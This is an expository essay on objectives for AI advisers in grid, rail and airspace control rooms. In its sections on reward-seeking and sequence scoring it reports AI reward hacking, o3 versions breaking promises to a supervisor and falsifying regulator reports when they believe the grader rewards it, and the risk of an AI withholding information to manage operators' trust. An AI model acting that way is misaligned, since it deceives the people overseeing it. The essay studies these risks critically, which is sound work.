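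Suppose the AI finds two switching plans for the line that will overload at 14:40. A simple one, at the nearby substation, leaves the line at 97% of its limit and takes six minutes to check. An elaborate one, involving three substations, leaves it at 90% and takes 15 minutes to check. Under the 2 − *ρ* reward, the simple plan scores 1.03 and the elaborate plan 1.10, so the AI proposes the elaborate one. An operator who starts checking it at 14:00 finishes at 14:15, five minutes after the last chance to order redispatch. Meanwhile, the operator watches the rest of the grid less closely. Carrying out the plan also requires coordinating with staff at three sites, one of which may have a maintenance crew that isn't in the AI's data.

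Developers can put some of this into the reward, but Tu and colleagues point out that many operating preferences are hard to express as numbers. In their method, a language model assesses the agent's behaviour against rules written in ordinary language, and an expert corrects questionable assessments. On two test grids, the language model's feedback made the agent safer, and the expert's corrections improved it further. This is still an objective for the AI alone, because the rules describe how to run the grid well and the score covers only the AI's output. An AI could score perfectly and still give advice that nobody has time to check.

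Zetto and colleagues judged every agent by how long it survived, which favours a reward based on survival alone. With that reward, their agent survived 7,937 of 8,064 steps on average, compared with 4,484 when the reward also covered costs, spare capacity and distance from the grid's usual configuration. Keeping the grid close to its usual configuration may well be useful to the people who have to understand it, but survival time doesn't measure that benefit.

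### When the score becomes the goal

An AI can also learn to pursue its score in ways that defeat the score's purpose. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example in which designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

Language models can form beliefs about the *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs, and act on those beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

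The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, got around this by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model, each on a large set of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it.

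The models were versions of o3 that OpenAI saved during capabilities training, without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

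This is good evidence that training on a score can produce reward-seeking, although it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. It applies more to language-model agents than to programs like Zetto and colleagues' agent, which receives line loads as input and has no representation of a grader. Small programs can still exploit a badly written reward, as the vacuum robot does.

Scoring the operator's final decision doesn't remove this problem and can add another. The score now depends on what the operator does, so an agent that has learned to please its grader might learn to influence the operator.

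### Expected team utility

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out what a team objective looks like in a simple case. A person sees the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The person then either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. The payoffs, in units of one right decision, are

| | Final decision is right | Final decision is wrong |
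|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case oneself | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Here *β* is the penalty for a mistake, and *λ* is the cost of the person's time and effort. If the AI is right with probability *p* and the person with probability *a*, the average payoffs are

*accept: p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β*

*solve: (1 + β)a − β − λ*

A rational person accepts when the first is at least as large as the second, which happens when

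*p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)*

For a person who is always right, with *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, the threshold is 75%. If the penalty for a mistake is five units, the threshold rises to about 92%. As the penalty grows, saving time matters less, and the person should accept advice only if the AI is about as accurate as they are.

*Expected team utility* is the average payoff over all cases when the person follows this rule. It differs from accuracy because the AI's answer has no effect on cases below the threshold, which the person solves anyway. Standard training rewards accuracy on every case. If a model is too simple to do well everywhere, this training may make it more accurate on cases where nobody will use its advice and less accurate on cases where the person relies on it.

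Bansal and colleagues trained models on this objective with two artificial datasets and four real ones, two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. They simulated a person who was always right, and set *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1. On an artificial dataset built to show the effect, a linear model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while expected team utility rose by 0.10 from 0.52. On the hospital data, accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, and expected utility rose from 0.69 to 0.76. Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve combinations of two model types and six datasets.

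But Bansal and colleagues also calculated the simulated team's actual payoffs from its right and wrong decisions. These payoffs fell on all four real datasets with both kinds of model. On the hospital data, for example, the team's payoff with the linear model fell from 0.80 to 0.765. To check whether training had merely stopped at a poor solution, they ran an exhaustive search on simplified datasets, and the mismatch remained. Searching directly for high actual payoffs found better models, but the gains on real data were below 0.01.

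One source of the mismatch is that the training objective can undervalue accepting a confident recommendation. It scores the team by the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If a well-calibrated model gives its recommendation 80%, the score is 0.8 in the 80% of cases where the recommendation is right and 0.2 in the others, which averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The objective therefore treats the recommendation as if it were right only 68% of the time. Accepting it has an average payoff of 0.6, more than the 0.5 from the person solving the case, but the objective values it at only 0.36. Training on this objective can therefore push a model towards being unsure. On one of the credit datasets, the model became unsure about everything and left all the work to the person, which lowered the actual payoff from 0.575 to 0.5.

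So the most accurate AI doesn't necessarily make the best team, but this way of training for the team did not improve real outcomes. A control room that wants to use a team objective should score what happens after each decision.

### A less accurate AI can make a better team

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. An operator who decides alone is right in 90% of cases, and the company can buy one of two AIs. AI A is right in 92% of cases and reports the same confidence in every case. AI B marks 70% of cases as "sure" and is right in 99% of those and 62% of the rest.

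| | Share of cases | AI is right | What the operator does | Team is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI A, all cases | 100% | 92% | accepts | 92% |
| AI B, sure | 70% | 99% | accepts | 99% |
| AI B, unsure | 30% | 62% | solves alone | 90% |

On its own, AI B is right in 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 62% = 87.9% of cases, so AI A is the better choice under an AI-only objective. But the operator and AI B together are right in 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 90% = 96.3% of cases, which means 37 mistakes in 1,000 cases instead of 80 with AI A. AI A makes fewer mistakes than the operator, but the operator can't catch them because AI A doesn't indicate which cases it is likely to get wrong.

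The team with AI B has *complementarity*, which means that it does better than either member would alone. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, write the condition as

*r(operator and AI) > max( r(operator alone), r(AI alone) )*

where *r* is the reward. For AI B, 96.3% is more than both 90% and 87.9%. For AI A, the team's 92% only equals what the AI achieves alone, so there is no complementarity, even though the operator does better than before.

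Chen and colleagues state the condition for each step of an interaction. This is too strict for a choice between accepting and solving, because the final decision in any single case is either the AI's or the operator's and can't beat both. The gain appears only in the average over many cases, and it arises because the operator and the AI are better at different ones. (Whether real teams manage this is a matter for experiments, which come later.)

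AI B's advantage depends on some numbers that the company may not know. One is the operator's accuracy on the cases that AI B finds hard. If that accuracy is *x*, the team does better with AI B as long as

*0.693 + 0.3x > 0.92*

which requires *x* to be above about 76%. Cases that are hard for an AI may well be hard for people too. An operator could be right in 90% of cases overall by being right in 96% of the easy ones and 76% of the hard ones, and then AI B would have no advantage at all.

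Another is the cost of solving a case. The operator solves 30% of cases with AI B and none with AI A, so AI B stops being better when

*0.3λ > 0.963 − 0.92*

or when *λ* is more than about 0.14 of a correct decision. This assumes that a wrong decision simply earns nothing. If it also carries a penalty *β*, the break-even cost is 0.14 × (1 + *β*), which is 0.86 for a penalty of 5. Costly mistakes thus justify much more of the operator's time, if there is any to spend. On an afternoon when the operator can solve only half of the unsure cases and has to accept AI B's advice on the others, the team is right 92.1% of the time, practically the same as with AI A.

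These break-even points bear on the main objection to team objectives, which is that they require a model of the operator that may be wrong or go out of date. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge much of this, noting that people vary, that their understanding of the AI changes with experience, and that a designer who underestimates the harm from mistakes may cause harmful ones. Their model assumes that people accept confident advice without thinking further, and they warn that doing so could be dangerous in practice because an AI can fail in unexpected ways.

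However, an AI-only objective also relies on an assumption about the operator. If the person in Bansal and colleagues' model accepts every recommendation, the team's payoff is (1 + *β*)*p* − *β*, which depends only on the AI's accuracy. A company that chooses AI A for its accuracy is in effect planning for an operator who never overrules it. Even a rough estimate of what operators do is likely to be better than this assumption.

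The estimate doesn't have to be precise, either. To choose between the two AIs, the company only needs to know whether operators are right in more than 76% of the hard cases, which it can test in a simulator. It should repeat the test from time to time, since operators may get worse as they handle fewer cases themselves. It should also retest AI B, because the advantage also disappears if AI B's accuracy on its "sure" cases falls below about 93%.

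### A budget for the operator's attention

In the example, the operator pays attention to every case. A real control room can't assume this, because an AI that asks for help too often wears out the person it is asking. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe a competition that included this cost in the objective. About 100 participants built agents to run part of a simulated grid for a week at a time, while lines failed at random. An agent could send an alarm to the operator when it expected to lose control, naming one of three regions. Each alarm drew on an *attention budget*:

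*after an alarm: budget − 1*

*otherwise: budget + 1.5 per day, up to a maximum of 3*

An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row and then had to wait 16 hours before sending another.

The alarm score was 100 if the grid survived the week. If it didn't, an alarm counted only if the agent had sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Later would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and earlier would be too vague. An alarm 35 minutes ahead could earn the full 100 points, falling to zero at either end of the window, and naming the wrong region cost a third of the points. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. The total was

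*score = 0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operating-cost score*

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 weeks. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four. The winner searched up to four steps (20 minutes) ahead for a sequence of actions that would relieve an overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted more readily to overloads, and 10% of the time it had too little budget left for an alarm, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one January week, the runner-up sent its last alarm more than an hour before the blackout and had no budget for another.

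Marot and colleagues also tested how well simple rules can predict an agent's failures. One rule, which sends an alarm when one line is out and another is overloaded, gave valid alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that never acts, but in only 10 for a capable agent. A better rule, which also simulates further line failures, raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The capable agent fixes the obvious problems that cause the passive agent to fail, so its remaining failures are harder to predict. Operators may therefore get less warning of the failures that a better AI still has.

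Under this scoring, an agent that had sent an alarm and was going to fail anyway could cheat by blacking out the grid on purpose at the time that earned the most points. Marot and colleagues looked for this in the best agents' blackouts and found no sign of it. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, found no papers by the winners, so there is little other documentation of how their agents worked.

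No operators took part in the competition, and its model of them is crude. In the model, attention recovers at the same rate during a storm as on a quiet night. An alarm 20 minutes before a failure counts as valid, but in the running example it would come too late for redispatch, which takes 30 minutes. Marot and colleagues' own account of trust also implies that a useful warning should use less of the attention budget than a false one, because it gives the operator more reason to listen next time, yet the competition deducted the same amount for both. The budget's advantage is that its assumptions are few and visible. For example, an operator can see that the AI may send three alarms in a row and object that this is too many.

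A more recent proposal doesn't treat all interruptions as equal. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) concerns language-model agents that can ask their users questions, and scores them by

*utility = task reward − weight × attention cost*

A question counts as using more attention if another language model rates it as hard to read or unnecessary. The weight is how much task reward one would give up to save a unit of attention. Nobody knows the right weight, but one can calculate the *break-even weight* at which two agents are equally good. Suppose one agent completes 90% of its tasks and uses 3 units of attention on average, while another completes 84% and uses 1. They are equally good if the weight is (0.90 − 0.84) / (3 − 1) = 0.03. A company then needs to decide only whether a unit of its operators' attention is worth more than 0.03 of task reward.

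This makes the objective less sensitive to one kind of error in the model of the operator. It doesn't help if the penalties for taking up the operator's attention are wrong. The paper compares its ratings with people's judgements on customer-service tasks, but a question that a customer would happily answer may be a burden to an operator with ten minutes to make a decision.

### Scoring the whole sequence

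Both approaches so far treat the operator as fixed. Bansal and colleagues' person always uses the same threshold, and the attention budget always refills at the same rate. But advice given today affects how people treat advice tomorrow. Chen and colleagues give the example of a programmer with an AI coding assistant. The programmer first accepts its suggestions quickly, becomes more careful after some bad ones, and relaxes again when the assistant proves reliable. They propose to train the AI on whole sequences of interaction, by choosing its policy so as to

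*maximise E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r<sub>T</sub> ], where r<sub>t</sub> = r(x<sub>t</sub>, h<sub>t</sub>, m<sub>t</sub>; history before t)*

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the situation at step *t*, *h<sub>t</sub>* is what the person does, and *m<sub>t</sub>* is what the AI does. E is the average over the sequences that could occur. Common training methods instead score each output separately, by how much people like it.

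Scoring each case separately can favour different advice from scoring the whole sequence of cases. Suppose a grid AI can present a plan either marked only "recommended" or with a note on what it hasn't checked. Operators decide faster without the note, and most plans are good, so scoring each case separately favours leaving it out. But after a month of good plans without notes, operators may stop asking about maintenance crews. Scoring the whole sequence would also count the bad switching action that eventually follows.

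Some researchers would say this is a matter for whoever designs the control room's procedures and has little to do with training the AI. Chen and colleagues answer that redesigning the procedures may not be enough, because an AI's behaviour changes what people pay attention to, when they verify its work and what they delegate. Their argument seems right for an AI that decides how to present its advice, but less convincing for a tool like GridOptions, which always presents its plans in the same tables.

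The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 70 researchers, and Chen and colleagues report no experiments testing it. They point out that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, while data on people working with AI are expensive to collect and often belong to private companies. This problem is especially severe in control rooms, because the sequences of events that matter most end in emergencies, which are rare.

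Developers of grid agents solved their data problem by building simulators. For sequence scores, they would also have to simulate operators, including how operators' trust rises and falls. The objection about wrong models is therefore stronger here than it was for Bansal and colleagues, whose model needs to predict whether an operator accepts a piece of advice. A sequence model also needs to predict how acceptance will change over months, and errors can accumulate over that time. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it tends to exploit whatever is unrealistic in a simulator.

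Rewarding an AI for long-run results also carries a danger if the model is right. Chen and colleagues discuss the objection that such an AI may shape people's trust and beliefs in ways they never agreed to, for example by withholding information to make them more sceptical. The objective rewards misleading an operator whenever doing so raises the total. Chen and colleagues conclude that this risk calls for more research, and Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that it should also affect how companies use such scores in the meantime. Comparing finished AIs over several months of simulator sessions would show which one makes operators careless, without training any AI to manage their trust.

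### An AI that is unsure of the goal

All of these objectives assume that designers can write down what the team should achieve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop this assumption. In their *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

*R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ)*

The reward depends on the state *s*, the human's action *a<sup>H</sup>*, the AI's action *a<sup>R</sup>* and a parameter *θ*, which represents what the human wants. Only the human knows *θ*. The AI starts with a probability for each possible value of *θ* and updates them as it watches the human act. It always aims to maximise the human's reward, which differs from copying the human's desires. If people want coffee in the morning, the AI should help them get it and shouldn't want coffee itself.

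Sharing the reward gives the AI a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a small game about paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at *θ* and a staple at 1 − *θ*. The human first makes two items in any combination. The AI then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the AI would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But an AI that sees two staples will infer a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the AI infers that both matter about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

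In a control room, an AI of this kind might be unsure how much the operator cares today about redispatch costs compared with the N-1 margin. It could ask, or offer two plans and learn from the operator's choice. An operator who knew this might reject a barely acceptable plan to teach the AI their priorities for the rest of the shift. This two-way exchange is closer to how colleagues work together than anything in the earlier objectives.

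Another difference from control rooms is that both players in the game see the full state, and only the goal is hidden from the AI. In the cases discussed so far, the AI more often lacked a fact, such as that a crew was in the substation. One can treat the crew as part of *θ*, so that switching there has a very low value, but *θ* stays the same throughout the game and so can't reflect crews arriving and leaving.

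An assistance game also needs a model of the operator, because the AI can learn about the goal only by assuming how people with different goals would act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this explicit in its version of the game, where the AI's beliefs follow from the human's actions only under a particular human policy. Suppose the operator rejects a cheap switching plan at 14:09. The operator may be concerned about security or a crew, or may not have had time to finish the check. An AI that assumes the operator was well informed and had plenty of time will conclude that the operator prefers redispatch, and will recommend more of it. Similarly, if the tired operator from the previous section puts off phoning the producers, the AI may conclude that the goal is to wait.

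Two sets of simulations show how much the AI's assumption about human rationality matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to perfect the AI expected the human's behaviour to be, and the AI did best with an intermediate setting. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from what it saw, and if it expected perfection, it couldn't tell many different goals apart. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants for a building game with eight different models of the human player, then tested each assistant with all eight. Those trained with models of a nearly rational player did worst. Real people are not close to rational, so designers should worry most about assuming that they are.

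An assistance game is less likely to go out of date in one way, because the AI keeps updating its beliefs about the goal. But its assumption about how goals lead to actions usually stays fixed. If operators learn to reject borderline plans to teach the AI, and the AI still reads every rejection as a sincere judgement, it will draw the wrong conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' best joint strategies assume that the two players have coordinated perfectly in advance, which they admit isn't feasible. A control room could achieve some of this coordination by agreeing on a few explicit signals. If operators had to mark each rejection as "unsafe", "too expensive", "missing information" or "no time", the AI would have much less to guess.

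The basic game also has only one human, but an operator works for a company, under a regulator and on behalf of the public. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that people with different interests may have an incentive to mislead an AI that is trying to learn what they all want.

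## Whose goals the joint decision should serve

Before developers can train an AI on an objective, someone has to decide whose goals go into it. The operator uses the advice and answers for the decision, which makes the operator's goals an obvious choice, but "the operator's goals" could mean several things. Operators hold most of their goals on behalf of other people. The employer wants a safe network at a reasonable cost, the regulator wants its rules followed, neighbouring control rooms rely on agreed arrangements, and the public wants electricity, trains and flights. Operators also have private interests, such as a quiet shift.

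### Where the goal could come from

An AI that follows the operator's own preferences can benefit from knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which producers answer the phone quickly. But preferences differ between shifts, and some have nothing to do with the job, as when a tired operator would rather wait than phone the producers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a philosophical critique of the idea that AI should satisfy people's preferences, argues that preferences can be incomplete, change over time or be morally unacceptable.

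An operator's private interests can be hard to separate from their duties, as workload shows. Mussi and colleagues include easing the operator's workload among the objectives for a grid assistant, which makes sense because an overloaded operator misses things. A lighter workload should count when it frees attention for the rest of the grid, but not when it only makes the shift more pleasant and leaves customers worse off. One practical test is whether the operator would be willing to write the reason in the log.

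Written procedures pass this test easily because they are the same for every shift and regulators can inspect them. *Beyond Preferences* supports a similar view, that an AI helping with a particular role should follow the norms appropriate to that role. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tests whether language models do this, using formal professional standards as the reference. It checks whether a model changes its behaviour when an exception changes the applicable rule, and whether it keeps its behaviour the same when the context changes but the rule doesn't.

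But procedures do not cover every situation. Mussi and colleagues describe grid engineers' work as complex decision-making rather than just following protocols. For example, when the TenneT operator gave up N-1 security to relieve an overloaded branch, he had to judge that the situation was bad enough to justify it.

The grid company's costs are easier to measure than most goals, and customers eventually pay many of them through their bills, so ignoring them would waste customers' money. However, the company's costs don't include all the harm its decisions cause. A blackout can cost a region far more than it costs the company, and emissions pollute the air that other people breathe.

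The public interest is what gives the other sources their authority, but an AI can't look it up. One approach is to add up what everyone wants. *Beyond Preferences* discusses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which assumes that every person and the AI satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The AI's utility for an outcome *x* must then be

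*U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + w<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>(x)*

where *U₁* is the first person's utility, and so on. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, but this requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's, which *Beyond Preferences* doubts is generally available. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that, in formal models with several stakeholders, no single objective can satisfy all of them at once. There is a democratic objection as well. An AI that acted on its own estimate of the public interest would be overruling the legislatures and regulators whose job is to settle such questions.

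The most defensible goal is therefore to fulfil the duties of the operator's role. Laws and procedures set the limits, accountable bodies decide how to trade one public aim against another, and operators use their knowledge of the day's conditions to decide the rest. Because the company writes many of the procedures, this partly gives it what it wants, which is a good reason for regulators to inspect the AI's objective as well as the rulebook. The duties also conflict with one another, which is a harder problem.

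### Duties that conflict

In airspace, safety conflicts with capacity. The minimum distance between aircraft isn't negotiable, but each extra aircraft in a sector adds a little to the controller's strain, and there is no obvious point at which the sector has too many. Mussi and colleagues mention another conflict, between flexibility and predictability. Rerouting flights at short notice helps with the immediate problem but makes planning harder across the network.

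On a railway, the unit used to measure delay can change which train it seems better to hold. Suppose a dispatcher can hold either an express with 500 passengers for 4 minutes or a regional train with 60 passengers for 10. Holding the express causes less train delay (4 minutes rather than 10), but holding the regional train causes less passenger delay (600 passenger-minutes rather than 2,000). If the regional train is the last connection to a village, its passengers may object to both measures.

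Making a grid more secure often costs money. In Tu and colleagues' tests, experts' corrections during training reduced the share of limits that the program broke from 4.3% to 2.5% on the smaller grid, but raised operating costs by about 10%. On the larger grid, the share fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, and costs rose by about 25%. Whether these reductions justify the added cost depends on how dangerous the violations were.

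Goals conflict most sharply when there isn't enough power for everyone. Operators may then use *load shedding*, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Suppose an operator has to shed 60 megawatts for an hour, and can disconnect either an industrial estate or three residential districts with many old, electrically heated homes. An AI that minimises lost economic output will probably recommend disconnecting the homes, while one that minimises the number of people without power will recommend disconnecting the estate. The American research organisation RAND warns that an AI might similarly divert energy away from older, less efficient homes to improve the grid's performance.

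*Beyond Preferences* describes alternatives to counting everyone equally, such as giving priority to the people who would be harmed most, or giving some people a veto. Load-shedding plans commonly give hospitals a similar priority. It's harder to be fair between districts. An AI that scores each emergency separately will disconnect the same district every time if that option always scores best. Sharing the burden requires a record of earlier cuts and a rule for taking turns. An operator with minutes to act shouldn't have to invent such a rule, so the company and the regulator should agree on one in advance.

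### Limits, weights and menus

For aims that no saving should override, developers can use *hard constraints*:

*minimise cost(a), subject to load<sub>l</sub>(a) ≤ limit<sub>l</sub> for every line l*

Here *a* is the action. The program may consider only actions that keep every line within its limit, however much money another action would save. The same method can rule out switching in a substation where a crew is working. In an emergency, though, there may be no action that satisfies every constraint, so someone must decide beforehand which to relax first. Many learning programs, including Tu and colleagues', penalize violations instead of ruling them out, which in effect allows a large enough gain elsewhere to outweigh breaking a limit.

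A *weighted sum*, like the one in GridOptions, lets every aim be traded against the others at rates set by the weights. *Beyond Preferences* considers a single score reasonable for narrow tasks without sharp moral or practical dilemmas, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Choosing tomorrow's switching plan is probably such a task, unlike choosing whom to disconnect.

Developers can also leave the choice of weights until later. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option improves on it in one aim without being worse in another. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) says grid operators can choose among such options according to their priorities. One way to find these options is to vary the weights, as GridOptions does. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) uses 49 sets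 of weights on a very small test grid to map the trade-offs between generation cost, deviation from the planned dispatch and stress on the network.

Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, apply this to switching. They train a series of programs, each with different weights on spare line capacity, closeness to the grid's usual configuration and infrequent switching. After each program is trained, an algorithm picks the next weights by estimating where the set of programs could improve most. On a test grid with five substations, where random failures disconnected lines up to twice a day, these programs kept the grid running for an average of 97.7% of a simulated week, compared with 58.6% for a program trained on line capacity alone.

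The comparison is biased towards the new method, because in each run Lautenbacher and colleagues compared the longest-surviving of several programs with a single program trained the usual way. They also tested on only two weeks of data. In Zetto and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, extra aims shortened survival instead, so the benefit probably depends on the details of the reward.

Varying the weights can also miss good compromises. Suppose plan A scores 10 for security and 0 for simplicity, plan B scores 0 and 10, and plan C scores 4 and 4. C is Pareto-optimal, because neither A nor B is at least as good on both aims. But if security has weight *w* and simplicity 1 − *w*, then A scores 10*w*, B scores 10(1 − *w*), and C always scores 4. Either A or B always scores at least 5, so C never has the highest score, even though many operators might prefer it. Lautenbacher and colleagues'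 method searches only for options that have the highest score under some set of weights, and GridOptions has the same limitation.

Operators then have to choose from the menu, which takes time, and they may not be able to say how much each aim matters to them. *ParetoChat* (2026) addresses this with an interface that translates requests in ordinary language into weights and other settings. The user can see and correct the translation, which is important because, as *ParetoChat* acknowledges, translating the request creates a new risk of misinterpretation.

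### A weight that reverses the recommendation

EU law says grid companies may *curtail* renewable power (order wind or solar plants to produce less) only if there is no alternative, or if other solutions would be disproportionately expensive or seriously endanger the grid. Software can't apply the word "disproportionately" without a number. In Germany, where the law gives renewable power priority, the network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2020), set a *minimum factor* of 10. Grid companies should therefore curtail renewable plants only if this usually avoids reducing at least ten times as much conventional generation.

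Grid companies convert the factor into an artificial price for curtailed renewable power and use that price instead of the actual cost to find the cheapest redispatch. FGH's *Variationsrechnung EE-Mindestfaktor* (2025), a study for the four German transmission companies, calculated a price of €943 per megawatt-hour for a factor of 10 and €393 for a factor of 5. For the case with no factor, it used the producers' actual subsidy of €49 to €73.

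Suppose the line in the running example will overload at 14:40, and a maintenance crew rules out switching. The operator can reduce the output of a nearby wind farm by 20 megawatt-hours or that of a distant gas plant by 140. The gas plant's reduction has to be seven times as large because little of its power flows over the line. Either way, other plants must replace the lost energy at €157 per megawatt-hour, but the gas plant saves €47 for each megawatt-hour it doesn't produce. The plants are invented, but their costs roughly fit FGH's prices.

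| | Factor of 10 | Factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Curtail the wind farm | 20 × (943 + 157) = €22,000 | 20 × (393 + 157) = €11,000 |
| Reduce the gas plant | 140 × (157 − 47) = €15,400 | 140 × (157 − 47) = €15,400 |
| Recommended action | reduce the gas plant | curtail the wind farm |

The forecast, the grid and the plants are the same in both columns. Only the weight has changed.

It's unusually clear who set this weight. The law allowed a range from 5 to 15. The regulator simulated a year of redispatch with different factors in that range, published provisional results and received comments from grid companies and the wind and solar industries, among others. BDEW (2020), the German energy industry association, commented that the regulator also needed the agreement of the federal environment agency. The grid companies must publish the resulting prices every year. An operator can therefore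 look up this weight, which wouldn't be possible if a developer had chosen it during training without disclosing it.

Even a public weight can work badly. FGH's simulations suggest that lowering the factor from 10 to 5 would reduce redispatch costs by 13% and CO₂ emissions by 7%. Emissions fall in the simulations despite weaker protection for renewables because the factor protects only German plants. With a factor of 10, the software often curtailed renewable plants abroad instead, and these accounted for 64% of the renewable energy it curtailed. Many of these plants were also less effective at relieving the congestion, so the software had to curtail more in total.

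FGH also considered a factor of 3 and no factor at all. A factor of 3 gave the lowest emissions, but compared with no factor, it cost €398 per tonne of CO₂ saved, while an emissions permit cost €71 at the time. The grid companies therefore argue for removing the factor. They have an interest in a cheaper and simpler process, but someone who values emissions cuts more highly can at least see what those cuts would cost.

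A public body should set weights like this one, because they trade public aims against each other. If operators set them, a wind farm's income could depend on who was on shift. The public body also needs to review the weights regularly, since the right weight depends on costs and on what neighbouring countries do. Operators should still be able to correct the AI's facts and choose between plans the rules allow.

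The screen should also show how close the choice was. In the example, the recommendation changes at a factor of 7. An operator who sees this knows that the choice of the gas plant depends on a policy as well as the physics of the grid. Staff can have more freedom to adjust weights that are less political. Mussi and colleagues describe automated rail systems in which supervisors adjust the criteria for prioritising trains. This seems reasonable as long as the system records each change and shows it to the next shift.

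### Several control rooms at once

The German factor's effect on plants abroad shows that one control room's goals can cause problems for its neighbours. If each control room has an AI that serves only its own area, the AIs could push overloads back and forth between areas. Giving them a common goal would help, but RAND simulations suggest that this may not be enough.

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, studied what happens to a grid as more of its operators gain AI. Their "operators" aren't control rooms. Some are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and the others are load aggregators, which choose how much to take for their customers. A generator's payoff is

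*payoff = −production cost − λ × |mismatch|*

where the mismatch is the gap between supply and demand across the whole grid, and *λ* is a large penalty. Aggregators face the same penalty, but gain from consumption instead of paying for production. At each step, the simulation disconnects some players from the communication network and picks one player at random. If that player is still connected, it chooses a new action *a* with a probability proportional to

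*exp( T × payoff(a) )*

Good actions are therefore more likely than bad ones, but mistakes happen. A higher *T* makes them rarer.

In the main experiment, players with AI could choose from all actions, while players without it could choose only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues tried 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI users of each type, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. They measured the total welfare of all players, which was best near 0. With three AI users of each type, welfare rose fairly quickly towards the best level and stayed relatively stable. With more AI users it rose even faster, but more runs then drifted towards a much worse state and didn't recover. Welfare in that state was around −4.5 million in the baseline simulation.

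The likely reason is that a player with a wider choice of actions can make bigger mistakes. If a generator suddenly cuts its output sharply, the next player may be unable to make up the difference, or may make another mistake. Players without AI can make only small mistakes, which others can easily correct. According to RAND's popular account, operators without AI struggled to make sense of the AI users' unexpected moves, but the model doesn't represent confusion, and in the paper the players without AI have a steadying effect.

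Three other advantages of AI (faster decisions, more reliable communication and a stronger tendency to pick the best action) didn't cause the same decline. Restricting AI users to small changes prevented the decline, but total welfare then settled at about −970,000, compared with about −15,000 when there were only a few unrestricted AI users. Limiting how much an AI may change at once could therefore make a grid more stable but leave it performing below its potential.

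A simulation like this can show that a problem follows from certain assumptions, but not how often it would occur in real grids. The most important assumption is that AI gives players more options without making them better at avoiding bad ones. A real AI that can evaluate more actions would probably also choose terrible ones less often, and Tapia and colleagues didn't test the two changes together. Their model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and they couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model it was based on. They describe the work as exploratory.

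Still, the players failed because they moved one at a time and couldn't coordinate a recovery, not because their goals conflicted. In this game, any action that improves one player's payoff improves total welfare by the same amount. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority might have achieved a recovery by getting several players to change course together.

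## Should the AI solve problems the way the operator does?

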